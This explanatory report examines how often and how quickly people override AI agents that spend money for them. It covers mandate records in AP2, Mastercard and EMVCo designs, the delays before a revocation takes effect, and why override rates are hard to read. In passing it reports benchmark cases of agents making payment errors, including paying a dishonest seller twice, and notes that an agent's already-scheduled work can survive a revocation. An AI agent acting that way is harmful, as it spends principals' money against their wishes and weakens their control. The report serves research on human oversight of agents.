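# Data sources for measuring how often, and how fast, people override AI agents' spending

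## What counts as an override, and what its frequency and delay mean

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching websites, filling in forms and running other software. Some agents can also make payments. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, uses the term "agentic commerce" for AI systems that find products, negotiate purchases and execute payments on behalf of users. People and companies who let an agent spend their money can set limits on it, and later tighten those limits or withdraw its permission to spend. How often and how fast they do so would be useful evidence about who controls the money. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a regular count. The evidence would have to come from records that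 companies keep for other purposes, and those records mix several kinds of event that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a household lets an agent spend up to $600 a month on groceries with a debit card. The agent fills a basket at an online supermarket and pays without asking. The parent who owns the card and switched the agent on is the *principal*, the person or organisation whose money the agent spends and who gave it the authority to do so. That authority is a *spending mandate*, a recorded grant with limits such as an amount, a merchant or a period. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly defines a mandate as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) also includes revocability in its definition of delegated authority, along with limited scope.

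*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the principal from the operator, who may approve or stop actions on the principal's behalf, and from people who are only affected by the results. In a household, one adult may fill all of these roles. In a company, the finance department may own the budget while an employee watches the agent, so a log that records only "user paused card" does not show whose decision it was.

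### Who handles the payment, and what each party can see

Even a small grocery order passes through several hands.

| Party | Part in the purchase | What it can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Owns the money and sets the limit | Alerts, receipts and the delivered food; also whether anybody wanted it |
| Agent provider | Runs the agent | The instructions, the basket, and changes to the mandate that the principal makes in its app |
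| Merchant | Sells the groceries | The basket and the price, but perhaps not that an agent placed the order |
| Processor | Handles card payments for the merchant | The amount, the payment credential, and whether the payment went through |
| Card network | Carries messages between the merchant's side and the bank | Merchant, card, amount and date |
| Issuing bank | Issued the card and holds the account | The payment, the balance and any block on the card, but often not the agent's limits |

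*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses transactions from a large US card network. The data include the merchant's name, a card identifier, the amount and the date for each transaction, but nothing about the goods. Such data can't show whether an $80 grocery order contained the right items.

Banks and merchants can also lack information about agents' purchases. According to the consultancy 11:FS's *Trust is the new infrastructure in agentic commerce*, an agent's purchase can look to the bank like any other online card payment, and the payment message may contain very little about the agent or the limits on its instructions. *Assessing the impact of agentic commerce on issuer fraud detection* adds that when an agent stands between shopper and shop, the bank loses the behavioural and device data it uses to judge whether a payment is legitimate. Visa's *Agentic commerce*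 describes a startup that sent a major beauty brand about $10 million a year in orders without the brand knowing an agent was involved.

New protocols may close some of these gaps. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides for signed mandates, with linked records of the basket and the payment. However, different parties hold the two records, and the agent must disclose only the conditions relevant to the purchase. A company that plays several of these roles sees more of the data.

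The agent provider may know that the parent revoked the mandate, the supermarket may know what was in the last basket, and the bank may know that a later payment failed, but only the parent knows whether the purchase was a mistake.

### Overrides and their look-alikes

An *override* is an act by the principal that narrows, suspends, ends or refuses the agent's use of a mandate the principal has already granted. The parent might lower the monthly limit from $600 to $300 (a *cap*), suspend the agent during a two-week holiday (a *pause*), withdraw its authority for good (a *revocation*), or refuse a single basket and leave the mandate otherwise unchanged. Most events that resemble overrides lack either an existing mandate or an act by the principal against it.

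The original $600 limit is not an override. If the agent reaches it on the 24th and a payment fails on the 25th, the mandate has worked as the parent wrote it. Expiry is not an override either. AP2 recommends that a mandate for unsupervised use last only as long as the agent needs for the task, so many mandates under that protocol would end without anyone deciding to end them. Raising a limit is a decision by the principal, but it permits spending rather than stopping it. So does what *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates, calls ratification, where a principal approves an action after the system has denied it or held it back.

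Other events stop the agent without the principal doing anything, such as an empty account or a decline by the bank's fraud software. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* gives the example of an assistant that reorders household goods and has a payment declined because the pattern looks unusual. The customer may never see a checkout screen or learn why the payment failed. Counting that decline as human control would be wrong, because the software blocked a purchase the customer had delegated to the assistant.

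These events can be hard to tell apart in a log. Stripe, a payments company that lets businesses issue their own cards, declines a payment when the card is inactive and also when the business's spending controls forbid it. The card may be inactive because somebody paused it. A payment that breaks the controls may have exceeded a cap that somebody lowered that morning, or a limit that has been in place since the first day. Telling these cases apart requires the dated history of changes to the card and its limits. The recorded reason for a cancellation does not help much either. Stripe's *The Card object* lists a rejected card design, a fulfilment error, loss and theft, none of which identifies an owner who took the card away from an agent.

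Under *Mandato*'s rules, the system permits an action, denies it, or escalates it, which means that the mandate covers the action but a person must confirm it. An escalation is not itself an override, because the principal has not yet acted. If she refuses, that counts as an override, because she is rejecting the agent's use of an existing mandate. It makes sense to count these refusals separately from unprompted overrides, since their number depends heavily on how often the agent asks. If the principal has granted no authority beforehand and must approve every finished basket, her refusal is not an override, because there is no mandate to override.

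Refunds and disputes concern purchases already made. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that US credit-card law lets a consumer dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. She may well get her money back, but the mandate still stands, so the agent can buy the same thing again. A dispute is therefore decent evidence that something went wrong but weak evidence that anyone restrained the agent.

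### The override rate depends on what it is a rate of

A raw count of overrides grows with the number of agents in use, so it needs a denominator. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by a stated exposure: mandates, mandate-days (one mandate in force for one day), transactions, or money spent. The choice of exposure can reverse which of two groups has the higher rate. The invented figures below compare month-long grocery mandates with one-day, single-errand mandates. For simplicity, the mandate-day totals include the few days lost to revocations.

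| | Month-long grocery mandates | One-day errand mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Mandates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mandate-days | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Purchases | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Money spent | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Overrides | 40 | 10 |
| **Overrides per 1,000 mandates** | 40 | 10 |
| **Per 1,000 mandate-days** | 1.3 | 10 |
| **Per 1,000 purchases** | 5 | 10 |
| **Per $100,000 spent** | 10 | 5 |

Principals override the grocery agents four times as often per mandate, but half as often per purchase and less than half as often per day. All three rates are correct. The rate per mandate is the chance that the principal steps in before the mandate ends, so it rises when mandates last longer. If a mandate lasts one day, the count misses a principal who would have lost patience on the third. The rate per purchase is the easiest to compare with an error rate, because errors also happen purchase by purchase.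 Rates per dollar mostly reflect the behavior of big spenders.

A published rate would also need a counting rule. If the parent pauses the agent at noon and revokes the mandate at six, that could count as one override or two. Either is fine as long as everyone who contributes data uses the same rule.

### Three delays

Suppose that at 09:00 the agent buys forty tins of cat food for a household without a cat. The parent's phone receives an alert at 09:02. She revokes the mandate at 14:00, and 14:05 is the last moment at which a payment could still pass under the old authority. From error to safety took five hours and five minutes, which splits as follows:

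- *Notice delay*, from the event that warrants an override until the principal is told: 2 minutes.
- *Decision delay*, from then until she gives the order: 4 hours 58 minutes.
- *Effect delay*, from the order until no further payment can pass: 5 minutes.

Notice delay measures the alerting system, decision delay measures the person, and effect delay measures the system that carries out the override. Another household might learn of the cat food from a bank statement three weeks later and revoke within a minute. Its total delay would be far longer even though the person reacted far faster, so the alert is the part that needs repair.

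The human part of the delay also includes time not spent deciding. The clock starts when the alert arrives, so decision delay includes an hour when the phone is in a coat pocket and the time the parent spends looking for the right menu. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A record of when she opened the alert and the settings page would show how much of the five hours was deliberation. Errors that nobody notices have no decision delay, so an average drawn from completed overrides describes only the cases that somebody caught.

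Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop what it has already set in motion, so the time of a "cancelled" message is a poor stand-in for the end of the effect delay. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted; the service executing the request has to cooperate. Zhu and Wang (2026) tested constructed cases of this kind in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Work that an agent had already scheduled still took effect in two runs that relied on a cancellation message alone and in one run that only retired the authority at its source. It did not take effect in the two runs where the receiving service had also put up its own barrier. Because the cases were constructed, they show that late payments can happen but not how often they do.

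With card payments, the bank first authorises the payment and the merchant later captures it, which is when the money moves. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* states that card status and spending controls do not apply at capture. Capture normally follows within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. If the agent had booked a hotel at 13:55, the parent's revocation at 14:00 would have stopped new authorisations within minutes, but the hotel could still have collected its money the following month. Anyone who reports an effect delay should therefore say whether it runs to the last possible authorisation or to the last movement of money.

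A similar delay exists in law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but at common law the principal may remain bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and does not know about the revocation. The paper proposes logging when the principal revoked authority, when the revocation reached each counterparty, and each refusal that followed. Such a log would record the effect delay almost exactly as defined here.

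Whom the principal tells also matters. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the US rules on electronic transfers, a consumer who gives somebody a card and the authority to use it is fully liable when that person exceeds the authority, until she notifies the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. The rule uses the word "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and does not mention AI agents. Goodwin reads US law as presuming a transfer authorised if the consumer supplied credentials so that an agent could pay, even if the agent did something she did not intend. On that reading, switching the agent off in its own app at 14:00 and telling the bank at 17:00 are two different orders, which may have different consequences for who pays. If a dataset records only one of these times, the measured delay depends on which one.

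### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

It is tempting to read a low override rate as good news. Let *e* be the share of the agent's purchases that are unwanted, and let *d* be the *detection share*, the fraction of unwanted purchases that the principal notices and acts on. If each detected error leads to one override, the rate per purchase is

*r* = *e* × *d* + *o*

where *o* stands for overrides made for other reasons: the family goes on holiday, money is tight, the parent wants to try a different service.

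With *o* set aside for now, two agents can have the same override rate even if one errs far more often. Suppose each makes 10,000 purchases. The first errs 5% of the time, making 500 unwanted purchases, and its principals detect and override 10% of them, or 50. The second errs 0.5% of the time, making 50 unwanted purchases, and its principals detect and override them all. Both agents have an override rate of 0.5%, but 450 of the first agent's unwanted purchases went unopposed.

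More override data cannot separate the error rate *e* from the share of errors that principals catch, *d*, because the count reflects only their product. An outside estimate of *e* puts an upper limit on *d*. Since the rate of overrides made for other reasons, *o*, cannot be negative, *d* is at most the override rate *r* divided by *e*. If the override rate is 0.5% and the error rate is 5%, principals catch at most 10% of the errors, and fewer if some of the overrides were about holidays rather than errors.

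Both quantities vary a great deal in practice. On the error side, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 AI models 80 payment tasks each, with real digital money and simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those, about 12% of all runs, involved a payment or budget error. Three models each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no such error. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. A household that changed models could therefore see *e* change sharply while its own vigilance stayed the same.

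These figures don't measure how often agents make mistakes when buying groceries, because Chen and colleagues planted traps, used small budgets and scored one run per task. Eighty tasks are also too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, even for the best models. The 95% interval for a score of 79 out of 80 is 93% to 100%, which is compatible with a true failure rate of either 5% or 0.5%, the two rates in the example above.

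Some of an agent's mistakes are easier to notice than others. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Live fish are easy to notice, but people discover duplicate payments and payments above the list price only if somebody compares receipts. These two kinds of payment were the main fault in 110 of the 175 failed runs that Chen and colleagues recorded.

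*d* has been measured in a different activity, programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed coding tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect which the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier work had turned out. A similar rise among shoppers would nearly double the overrides that errors cause, with no change in the agent. How far the figure applies to spending is a guess. Participants had to sign off each piece of work, which a household with an automatic grocery order does not, though the household can see wrong groceries once they are delivered.

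Subscriptions are closer to that situation, since the money leaves unless somebody acts. Einav and colleagues compared ordinary months with months in which a subscriber's card was replaced and the subscriber usually had to enter new details to keep the service. Cancellations rose sharply in the replacement months at all ten services they studied. In their model of inattention, subscribers made an active choice in about 18% of ordinary months, ranging from 4% to 50% across services. At 18%, somebody who no longer wants a service takes five or six months on average to make a choice about it. A second model, in which people pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, fit the data about equally well, and Einav and colleagues could not tell which was right. Under either model, a low cancellation rate is poor evidence of satisfaction, and I see no reason to treat a low revocation rate for agents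 as better evidence.

A high override rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from a bad agent, a careful owner or a nervous one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight and recommends reviewing individual cases as well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with oversight of AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. By that standard, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". Override counts for agent spending also need to be compared with an estimate of errors that does not depend on the principal having noticed them. To get one, an auditor could go through a random sample of receipts with the household and ask which purchases it wanted, or a researcher could plant a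 few harmless mistakes, with consent, and count how many the household catches.

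## Mandate records held by payment networks

A bank or card network could count overrides directly if it held a dated record of every spending mandate, including when the principal narrowed or withdrew it. Payment companies have begun to design mandate records. The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common set of rules for purchases by AI agents that Google published in 2025. Mastercard, Visa and EMVCo, the body that writes technical specifications for card payments, are working on related systems. Most of these designs document how a principal grants authority far more thoroughly than how the principal withdraws it, because their makers wanted evidence for disputes about purchases, and a withdrawn mandate produces no purchase.

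Version 0.2 of AP2 dates from April 2026 and added purchases made while the user is away, according to *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis by Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026). They found no complete public deployment to study, so they built a test system. AP2 therefore shows which records would exist if companies adopted it, but has produced no known data on overrides. The rules may also change, because Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys (logins without passwords). Two FIDO working groups will continue standardising it, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

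### How a purchase works under AP2

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles, though one company may play several of them. The card network and the issuing bank are not among the five, and AP2 does not change how either processes payments, as Aviv and colleagues note. The table shows what each party does and, according to AP2, which records it may be able to supply in a dispute.

| Party | Part in the purchase | Records it may be able to supply |
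|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, fills the basket and makes the purchase | Checkout mandate, payment mandate and both receipts |
| Trusted surface | Shows the principal what she is approving and obtains her consent; may not run on a language model | None listed |
| Merchant | Supplies and signs the basket | Checkout mandate and receipt |
| Credential provider (such as a digital wallet) | Checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential | Payment mandate and receipt |
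| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the credential fits this basket and handles the payment | Payment mandate and receipt |
| Card network (outside the five roles) | Carries the payment messages | Payment mandate and receipt, if it receives them |

The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and the *payment mandate* covers how it may pay. Each has two stages. An *open mandate* sets conditions, such as permitted shops or a maximum amount. A *closed mandate* authorises one finished basket or one exact payment.

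Suppose the parent from the earlier example wants groceries ordered while she is at work. The purchase would run as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts an open checkout mandate that names two supermarkets and an open payment mandate that sets a spending limit.
2. The trusted surface, perhaps a page in her wallet app, displays both. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the surface creates the signed mandates.
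3. She leaves. The agent fills a basket at one of the supermarkets, which signs it.
4. The agent writes closed versions of both mandates for this basket and signs them with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so no other program can use them.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate against its conditions and releases a payment token, a stand-in for the card number.
6. The supermarket checks the checkout mandate, and its processor takes the payment. Each signs a receipt that reports success or an error.

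Either the parent or the company that provides the agent may sign in step 2. In AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the parent can sign with a credential from an outside issuer, or the company can sign with its own key after obtaining her consent. When the company signs, the record shows that it vouches for someone's approval, but in a shared household the record may not show who approved.

A full set of these records would supply much of the data needed for the denominator of an override rate, namely the number of mandates used, the number of purchases made and the amount spent. How long each mandate was in force would be harder to calculate, because creation and expiry times are optional for mandates, although every receipt must carry a creation time. The merchant's and the credential provider's files would also lack any open mandate that the agent never used.

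### Each party sees only part of the mandate

AP2 protects shoppers' privacy through *selective disclosure*. The signed mandate replaces each sensitive item with a hash, a code computed from that item. The agent reveals only the items that a given party must check, and that party recalculates the hashes to confirm that the items match what the principal approved. A supermarket can verify that it is on the permitted list without learning which competitors are also on it. AP2 also allows decoy hashes, which conceal how many items remain hidden.

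Splitting purchase records between companies protects the household's privacy but makes overrides harder to count. The supermarket holds the basket and the credential provider holds the budget, which is part of the payment mandate, but neither holds both. Both records carry the same code for the basket, so an investigator with access to both can join them, which AP2 intends for disputes. However, AP2 sets no rule on how long anybody must keep the records and has no standard way to request them. The AP2 specification says an automatic method for retrieving checkout mandates "would provide substantial utility", but the current version does not include one. It is also unclear whether researchers could use joined records without exposing what families buy.

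### AP2 has no record of a withdrawal

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of how agents obtain permission to act, that a person should be able to delegate a limited task, see what the agent did, intervene while it is working and contest the result afterwards. AP2's mandates record the limits, its receipts record what happened, and the two together help with a dispute. Version 0.2 defines no message for intervention and therefore no record of it. A party that rejects a mandate can choose among four standard errors, none of which means that the principal has withdrawn her permission: the mandate failed verification, a condition could not be resolved, the mandate does not approve the action, or the party does not accept mandates at all.

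AP2 leaves the matter to the shopping agent, which "SHOULD" (strong advice in a technical standard, but not an obligation) let users manage their active mandates. If the parent presses "stop" in the agent's app, the provider can refuse to let the agent's key sign any more closed mandates. That could work within seconds, but the override would appear only in the provider's usage data. The supermarket and the credential provider would see only that orders had stopped, which could also happen because the family was on holiday. AP2 mentions that an outside trusted surface, such as a separate wallet app, might also manage mandates, but treats this as beyond its scope.

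Lowered caps are even harder to recognise. Nobody can edit a signed mandate without breaking the signature, so lowering a limit means signing a new mandate. AP2's budget condition adds up the payments made under a single mandate, and a replacement starts again from zero. Suppose the family has spent $240 of its $600 when the parent decides that $300 is enough for the month. Her new mandate has to allow $60, because a mandate for $300 would let the agent spend $540 in all. The files would then contain a mandate for $600 and another for $60, and nothing would show that the second was meant to reduce the first rather than cover a separate errand. The old mandate would also remain valid until it expired, unless the agent's provider blocked it.

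AP2 also produces mandate changes that look like overrides but are not. After a successful purchase, the agent narrows the open mandate, often so far that the agent cannot use it again. If a provider logged these changes as "mandate narrowed", an analyst who treated those entries as overrides would count every ordinary purchase as one.

Refusals pose the opposite problem, because they leave almost no record. A merchant that can't tell whether a basket meets the conditions may return an error and bring the principal back to confirm the purchase. If she refuses, that is an override, since she had already granted a mandate. But a trusted surface creates a signed mandate only when she agrees, so her refusal leaves just an error receipt with no completed purchase after it. The same trace would appear if she never saw the request or the agent went to another shop. The company that runs the confirmation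 screen may keep a better record.

AP2 could be extended to support revocation. Its mandates use a standard digital credential format, and implementers may include any field the format offers. One optional field points to a place where others can check whether a credential is still valid. A wallet company could use this field to support revocation, although AP2's own verification steps do not mention such a check. Alternatively, someone could define a new condition that a mandate is valid only while its status is active. AP2 instructs verifiers to reject any condition they do not recognise, so such a mandate would fail at every shop that had not upgraded. That is safe, but it would reduce sales, and early adopters would bear most of the loss.

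*Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group Banking Industry Architecture Network (BIAN), makes a related complaint about version 0.1. That version had no way to revoke an agent in operation, so removing one from the approved list required a manual update at every payment processor. BIAN is promoting its own additional layer. Version 0.2 has since added conditions to each mandate, but it still lets merchants and others rely on lists of trusted agent providers. If a processor removed a provider from its list, the agents of all that provider's customers would stop working there. In the data, this would look like a wave of revocations, even though no principal had requested any.

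### Expiry can take the place of revocation

AP2 advises keeping open mandates short-lived, which makes sense for safety because a forgotten or stolen mandate soon becomes useless. The samples in its documentation expire after one hour. Such a short life also removes most of the reason to revoke a mandate. A parent who has lost patience with the agent can decline to sign the next one, which gives her back control of the money as surely as revoking would but leaves no event to count.

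The protocol's budget condition adds to this effect because it sets a total for the whole mandate, with no monthly reset. A separate recurrence condition can be set to monthly, but it limits how often the agent may pay and does not refill the budget. With AP2's current conditions, a household that wants several grocery orders within $600 a month would need a new mandate every month.

In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 households decide to stop using their agents for good during a 30-day month, with the decisions spread evenly across the month. A household revokes its mandate if more than ten days remain on it and otherwise lets it run out. Renewal dates for the year-long mandates are spread evenly across the year.

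| Length of each mandate | Households that decide to stop | Recorded revocations | Mandates left to lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 30 | about 29 | about 1 |
| One month | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| One hour | 30 | 0 | 30 |

People behave identically in all three rows, but an analyst who saw only revocations would conclude that households with year-long mandates were unhappy and those with hourly ones were content. A fall in revocations over several years might also mean only that engineers had followed the advice to shorten expiry times.

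Statisticians call this problem *censoring*, because observation ends before the event can happen. Common methods for handling it assume that the people who drop out of view resemble those who remain. That assumption is doubtful here, since people who want to stop are the most likely to let a mandate lapse. Renewal records would help, because a credential provider could check whether a new mandate for the same card and agent followed within a week of the last one. A gap would still be ambiguous, since the family may just have enough food, but a sudden rise in gaps after a faulty update to the agent would suggest that people were choosing not to renew.

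### How a revocation reaches the checkout

For a mandate to end before its expiry date, whoever checks it has to learn that it was cancelled. There are three basic ways to arrange this, and each implies a different delay before the cancellation takes effect.

| Method | What happens at each purchase | Longest effect delay | What it leaves to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live check | The verifier asks a central service whether the mandate is still valid | Usually seconds | The revocation and every later attempt to pay |
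| Status list | The verifier consults a saved copy of a published list | Time between updates plus the life of the saved copy | Changes from one list to the next |
| Short expiry | The verifier looks only at the expiry date | The mandate's remaining life | Nothing |

A live check with a central service stops payments fastest and provides the richest data. The service would record when the principal revoked the mandate and when the agent last tried to use it, so it could measure how often agents attempt payments under revoked mandates. But its operator would also see where the agent shops. The operator must also decide what happens when the service is down. If payments then go through unchecked, the actual delay before a revocation takes effect can be much longer than normal.

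A status list is a table with one entry per mandate, marked as valid or revoked and in some designs as suspended. Take a publisher that rebuilds its list every 60 seconds and a supermarket that keeps each copy for 5 minutes. In the worst case, the parent revokes just after a rebuild, so her order waits 60 seconds for the next one. If the supermarket downloaded the old list just before the new one appeared, it goes on using the old list for another 300 seconds. The longest effect delay is

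60 + 300 = 360 seconds, or about 6 minutes,

plus whatever time the messages take to travel.

The average revocation time, defined here as the time until no shop accepts the mandate, is longer for an agent that can use more shops. If the agent can use only one supermarket, which renews its copy of the list on a fixed schedule, a revocation at a random moment waits on average 30 seconds for the rebuild and another 150 seconds for the next download, or 3 minutes in total. If the agent can use hundreds of shops, at least one will probably have downloaded the old list just before the new one appeared, so the average under the same system is close to 30 + 300 seconds, or 5.5 minutes.

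If a mandate can end only by expiring, a one-hour mandate could stay usable for up to an hour after the parent changes her mind, or 30 minutes on average if she does so at a random point in that hour. The provider could stop the agent sooner by refusing to sign, with expiry as the fallback if the provider does not respond.

All of these figures are calculated from settings, and a real system may perform worse. One reason is that, under AP2, the credential provider releases a payment token before the merchant charges it, and ending the mandate does not by itself recall that token. In a passage about agents that try to spend the same authority twice, AP2 allows credential providers, networks and processors to cancel tokens they have already issued, but does not require them to. A researcher measuring the effect delay would therefore want to know when each token stopped working.

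A status list could also serve as a data source. Anyone permitted to download it could save every version and count the entries that changed from "valid" to "revoked", producing a minute-by-minute series without names or purchases. The series would be crude. Capping an agent's spending would appear as a revocation if the old mandate was retired, but would not appear if it was left to expire. Revocations prompted by lost phones and fraud alerts would be mixed with principals' deliberate decisions, and the length of the list might not match the number of mandates in force. Even so, outsiders could infer from an abrupt jump that something had gone wrong.

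### Card tokens and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Card networks can already give an agent its own payment token, which can be turned off without cancelling the card. Token records are therefore a natural place to look for pauses and revocations.

The *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a payments company that Visa owns, describes how a mandate record begins. The agent asks Cybersource to enrol the customer's card, and Cybersource creates a token with the status "PENDING". The token becomes active when the customer proves her identity. Later she asks the agent to buy something and proves her identity again, and Cybersource returns an instruction ID for that purchase. Enrolment, activation and instruction are separate steps, so each could have its own timestamp in a log.

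The end of a token's life is harder to interpret. An example record in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* lists the "state" as "ACTIVE" and the "creator" as "testrest", which looks like the name of a test account, not of a cardholder. The person or program that created a record may not be the one that later changed it. The current state also doesn't show earlier changes. For example, a token that someone paused on Monday and restored on Friday would be "ACTIVE" on Saturday.

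As with the Stripe cards described earlier, counting overrides would require a dated history of changes. It would also require a code showing who ordered each change, because the parent, the bank or the agent company may turn off a token. Visa's system links a passkey to a specific combination of device and card, which could help show where an order came from.

Token records may also not show spending caps. If the limit belongs to the customer's instruction and not to the token, lowering it leaves the token "ACTIVE", so a researcher would need the history of both the instruction and the token.

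Mastercard's Agent Pay programme registers and authenticates AI agents before they can make payments on its network. Mastercard has also introduced Verifiable Intent, which Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) describes as a way to link the consumer's authorisation, her instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that Mastercard plans to build it into Agent Pay and has published the specification and a first working version as open source. Like AP2, Verifiable Intent can support a dispute without exposing the rest of the transaction data.

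Under Verifiable Intent, proof of the customer's authorisation travels with the transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. This helps establish whether a customer authorised a purchase, but it is much less useful for counting withdrawals, because after a principal revokes a mandate, there may be no further transaction to record the revocation. Unless a separate service also stores the revocation, the network can detect it only if the agent tries to pay again and something checks the mandate's status. Verifiable Intent could therefore give a good count of purchases made under delegated authority, but not of overrides.

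### EMVCo's proposal for a shared record

American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa jointly own EMVCo, so its specifications can reach most of the world's card payments. EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September and invited comments until the end of that month. The draft proposes *Intent Services*, which would let authorised companies register, look up and manage what a consumer has permitted before, during and after a purchase. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, says recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may require a shared "state" that persists from one transaction to the next. EMVCo presents Intent Services as a complement to cryptographic proofs such as Verifiable Intent.

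PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the need with a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. A first purchase of $70 is within the limit, and the next two may be as well, but the fourth could exceed it even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

| Date | Shop | Amount | Total if the payment passes | Within $300? |
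|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | A | $70 | $70 | Yes |
| 9 September | B | $90 | $160 | Yes |
| 15 September | A | $80 | $240 | Yes |
| 22 September | C | $85 | $325 | No |

Shop C sees one harmless order for $85. The bank sees all four payments if they use the same card, but it may not know about the spending limit. A shared record of the limit and the running total would let the payment companies refuse the last order. That refusal would not be an override, because it would enforce the original limit.

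Now suppose she lowers the limit from $300 to $200 on 18 September, when the agent has already spent $240, and the agent tries to spend another $40 on the 22nd. The old limit would have allowed the payment, since the total would have been $280. This time the payment fails because of her override, and the delay between her order and its effect can in principle be measured. The agent obeyed the limit in force when it spent the $240, but if the shared record keeps only the latest state, an analyst will see $240 spent against a $200 limit and may conclude that the agent overspent. To show that a person tightened the limit, the record has to preserve the old value and the time of the change.

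EMVCo's announcement describes the draft's data fields by category, which allows a comparison with what an override log would need.

| What an override log needs | What EMVCo's announcement describes |
|---|---|
| One reference for the mandate that works across merchants | Companies can register and reference an intent |
| Whether the mandate is active now | Lifecycle and state information |
| Earlier states, limits and the times of changes | No detail |
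| Who ordered each change | No detail |
| A mark on payments that agents make | A possible subject of later work |
| Access to the data | Authorised retrieval of intent-related data |

Intent Services are the most likely of the systems discussed here to become the first log of overrides that spans several networks. They cover long-lasting authority, which people must explicitly revoke or change, whereas a one-hour mandate can expire without any action. They would also collect in one place the information that AP2 spreads across merchants, wallets and agents. Subscription Insider points out that a merchant facing a dispute over a recurring purchase needs to know what the agent was allowed to do at the time, since the customer may have changed her instructions. This requires a dated history of those instructions, so the industry has a commercial reason to store the data a researcher would want.

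The obstacles are considerable. The framework was still a consultation draft in September, and, as PYMNTS notes, nobody has to adopt Intent Services. The services cover only cards, so bank transfers and blockchain payments would need other sources. The mark for agent payments is important because without it a network cannot tell how many agent transactions took place outside the shared service, and early users of the service are unlikely to be typical. Even a perfect log would begin only when the principal's order arrives. It could supply an override rate and an effect delay, but measuring the notice and decision delays would require times from the company that alerted her.

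For now, banks often don't know the spending limit a shopper gave an agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a November discussion of how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software, held at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. According to the article, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. AP2 might not change that, because it makes sharing the payment mandate with the network and the issuing bank optional. At the same event, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. If courts or regulators took that view, exactly when a customer changed her instructions could decide who pays, so banks and agent providers would have a strong reason to record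 the time.

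## Checkout confirmations and company-card approvals

Many shopping agents stop before paying and ask the principal to approve the basket. The principal's answer is easier to time than most overrides, since the basket appears on screen at a definite moment and the principal responds by pressing a button. AP2 also supports such purchases, but its signed records contain little evidence of refusals. The company that runs the approval screen could keep a much fuller log of when the basket was shown and whether the principal approved it, edited it, refused it, left the screen without answering, or let the request time out.

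### From a log to a refusal rate

Suppose the parent's grocery mandate of $600 a month has always required the agent to ask before it buys a basket above $100. Over three months the agent buys 40 small baskets without asking and shows her ten larger ones. A request expires after 30 minutes. The log, which is invented, looks like this:

| Basket | Total | What the parent did | Seconds from display to answer |
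|---|---|---|---|
| A | $112 | Approved | 8 |
| B | $140 | Approved | 12 |
| C | $105 | Approved | 15 |
| D | $180 | Edited, then approved | 95 |
| E | $130 | Refused | 40 |
| F | $125 | Approved | 20 |
| G | $210 | Refused | 240 |
| H | $118 | Abandoned | No answer |
| I | $160 | Let it time out | No answer |
| J | $145 | Approved, but the bank declined the payment | 25 |

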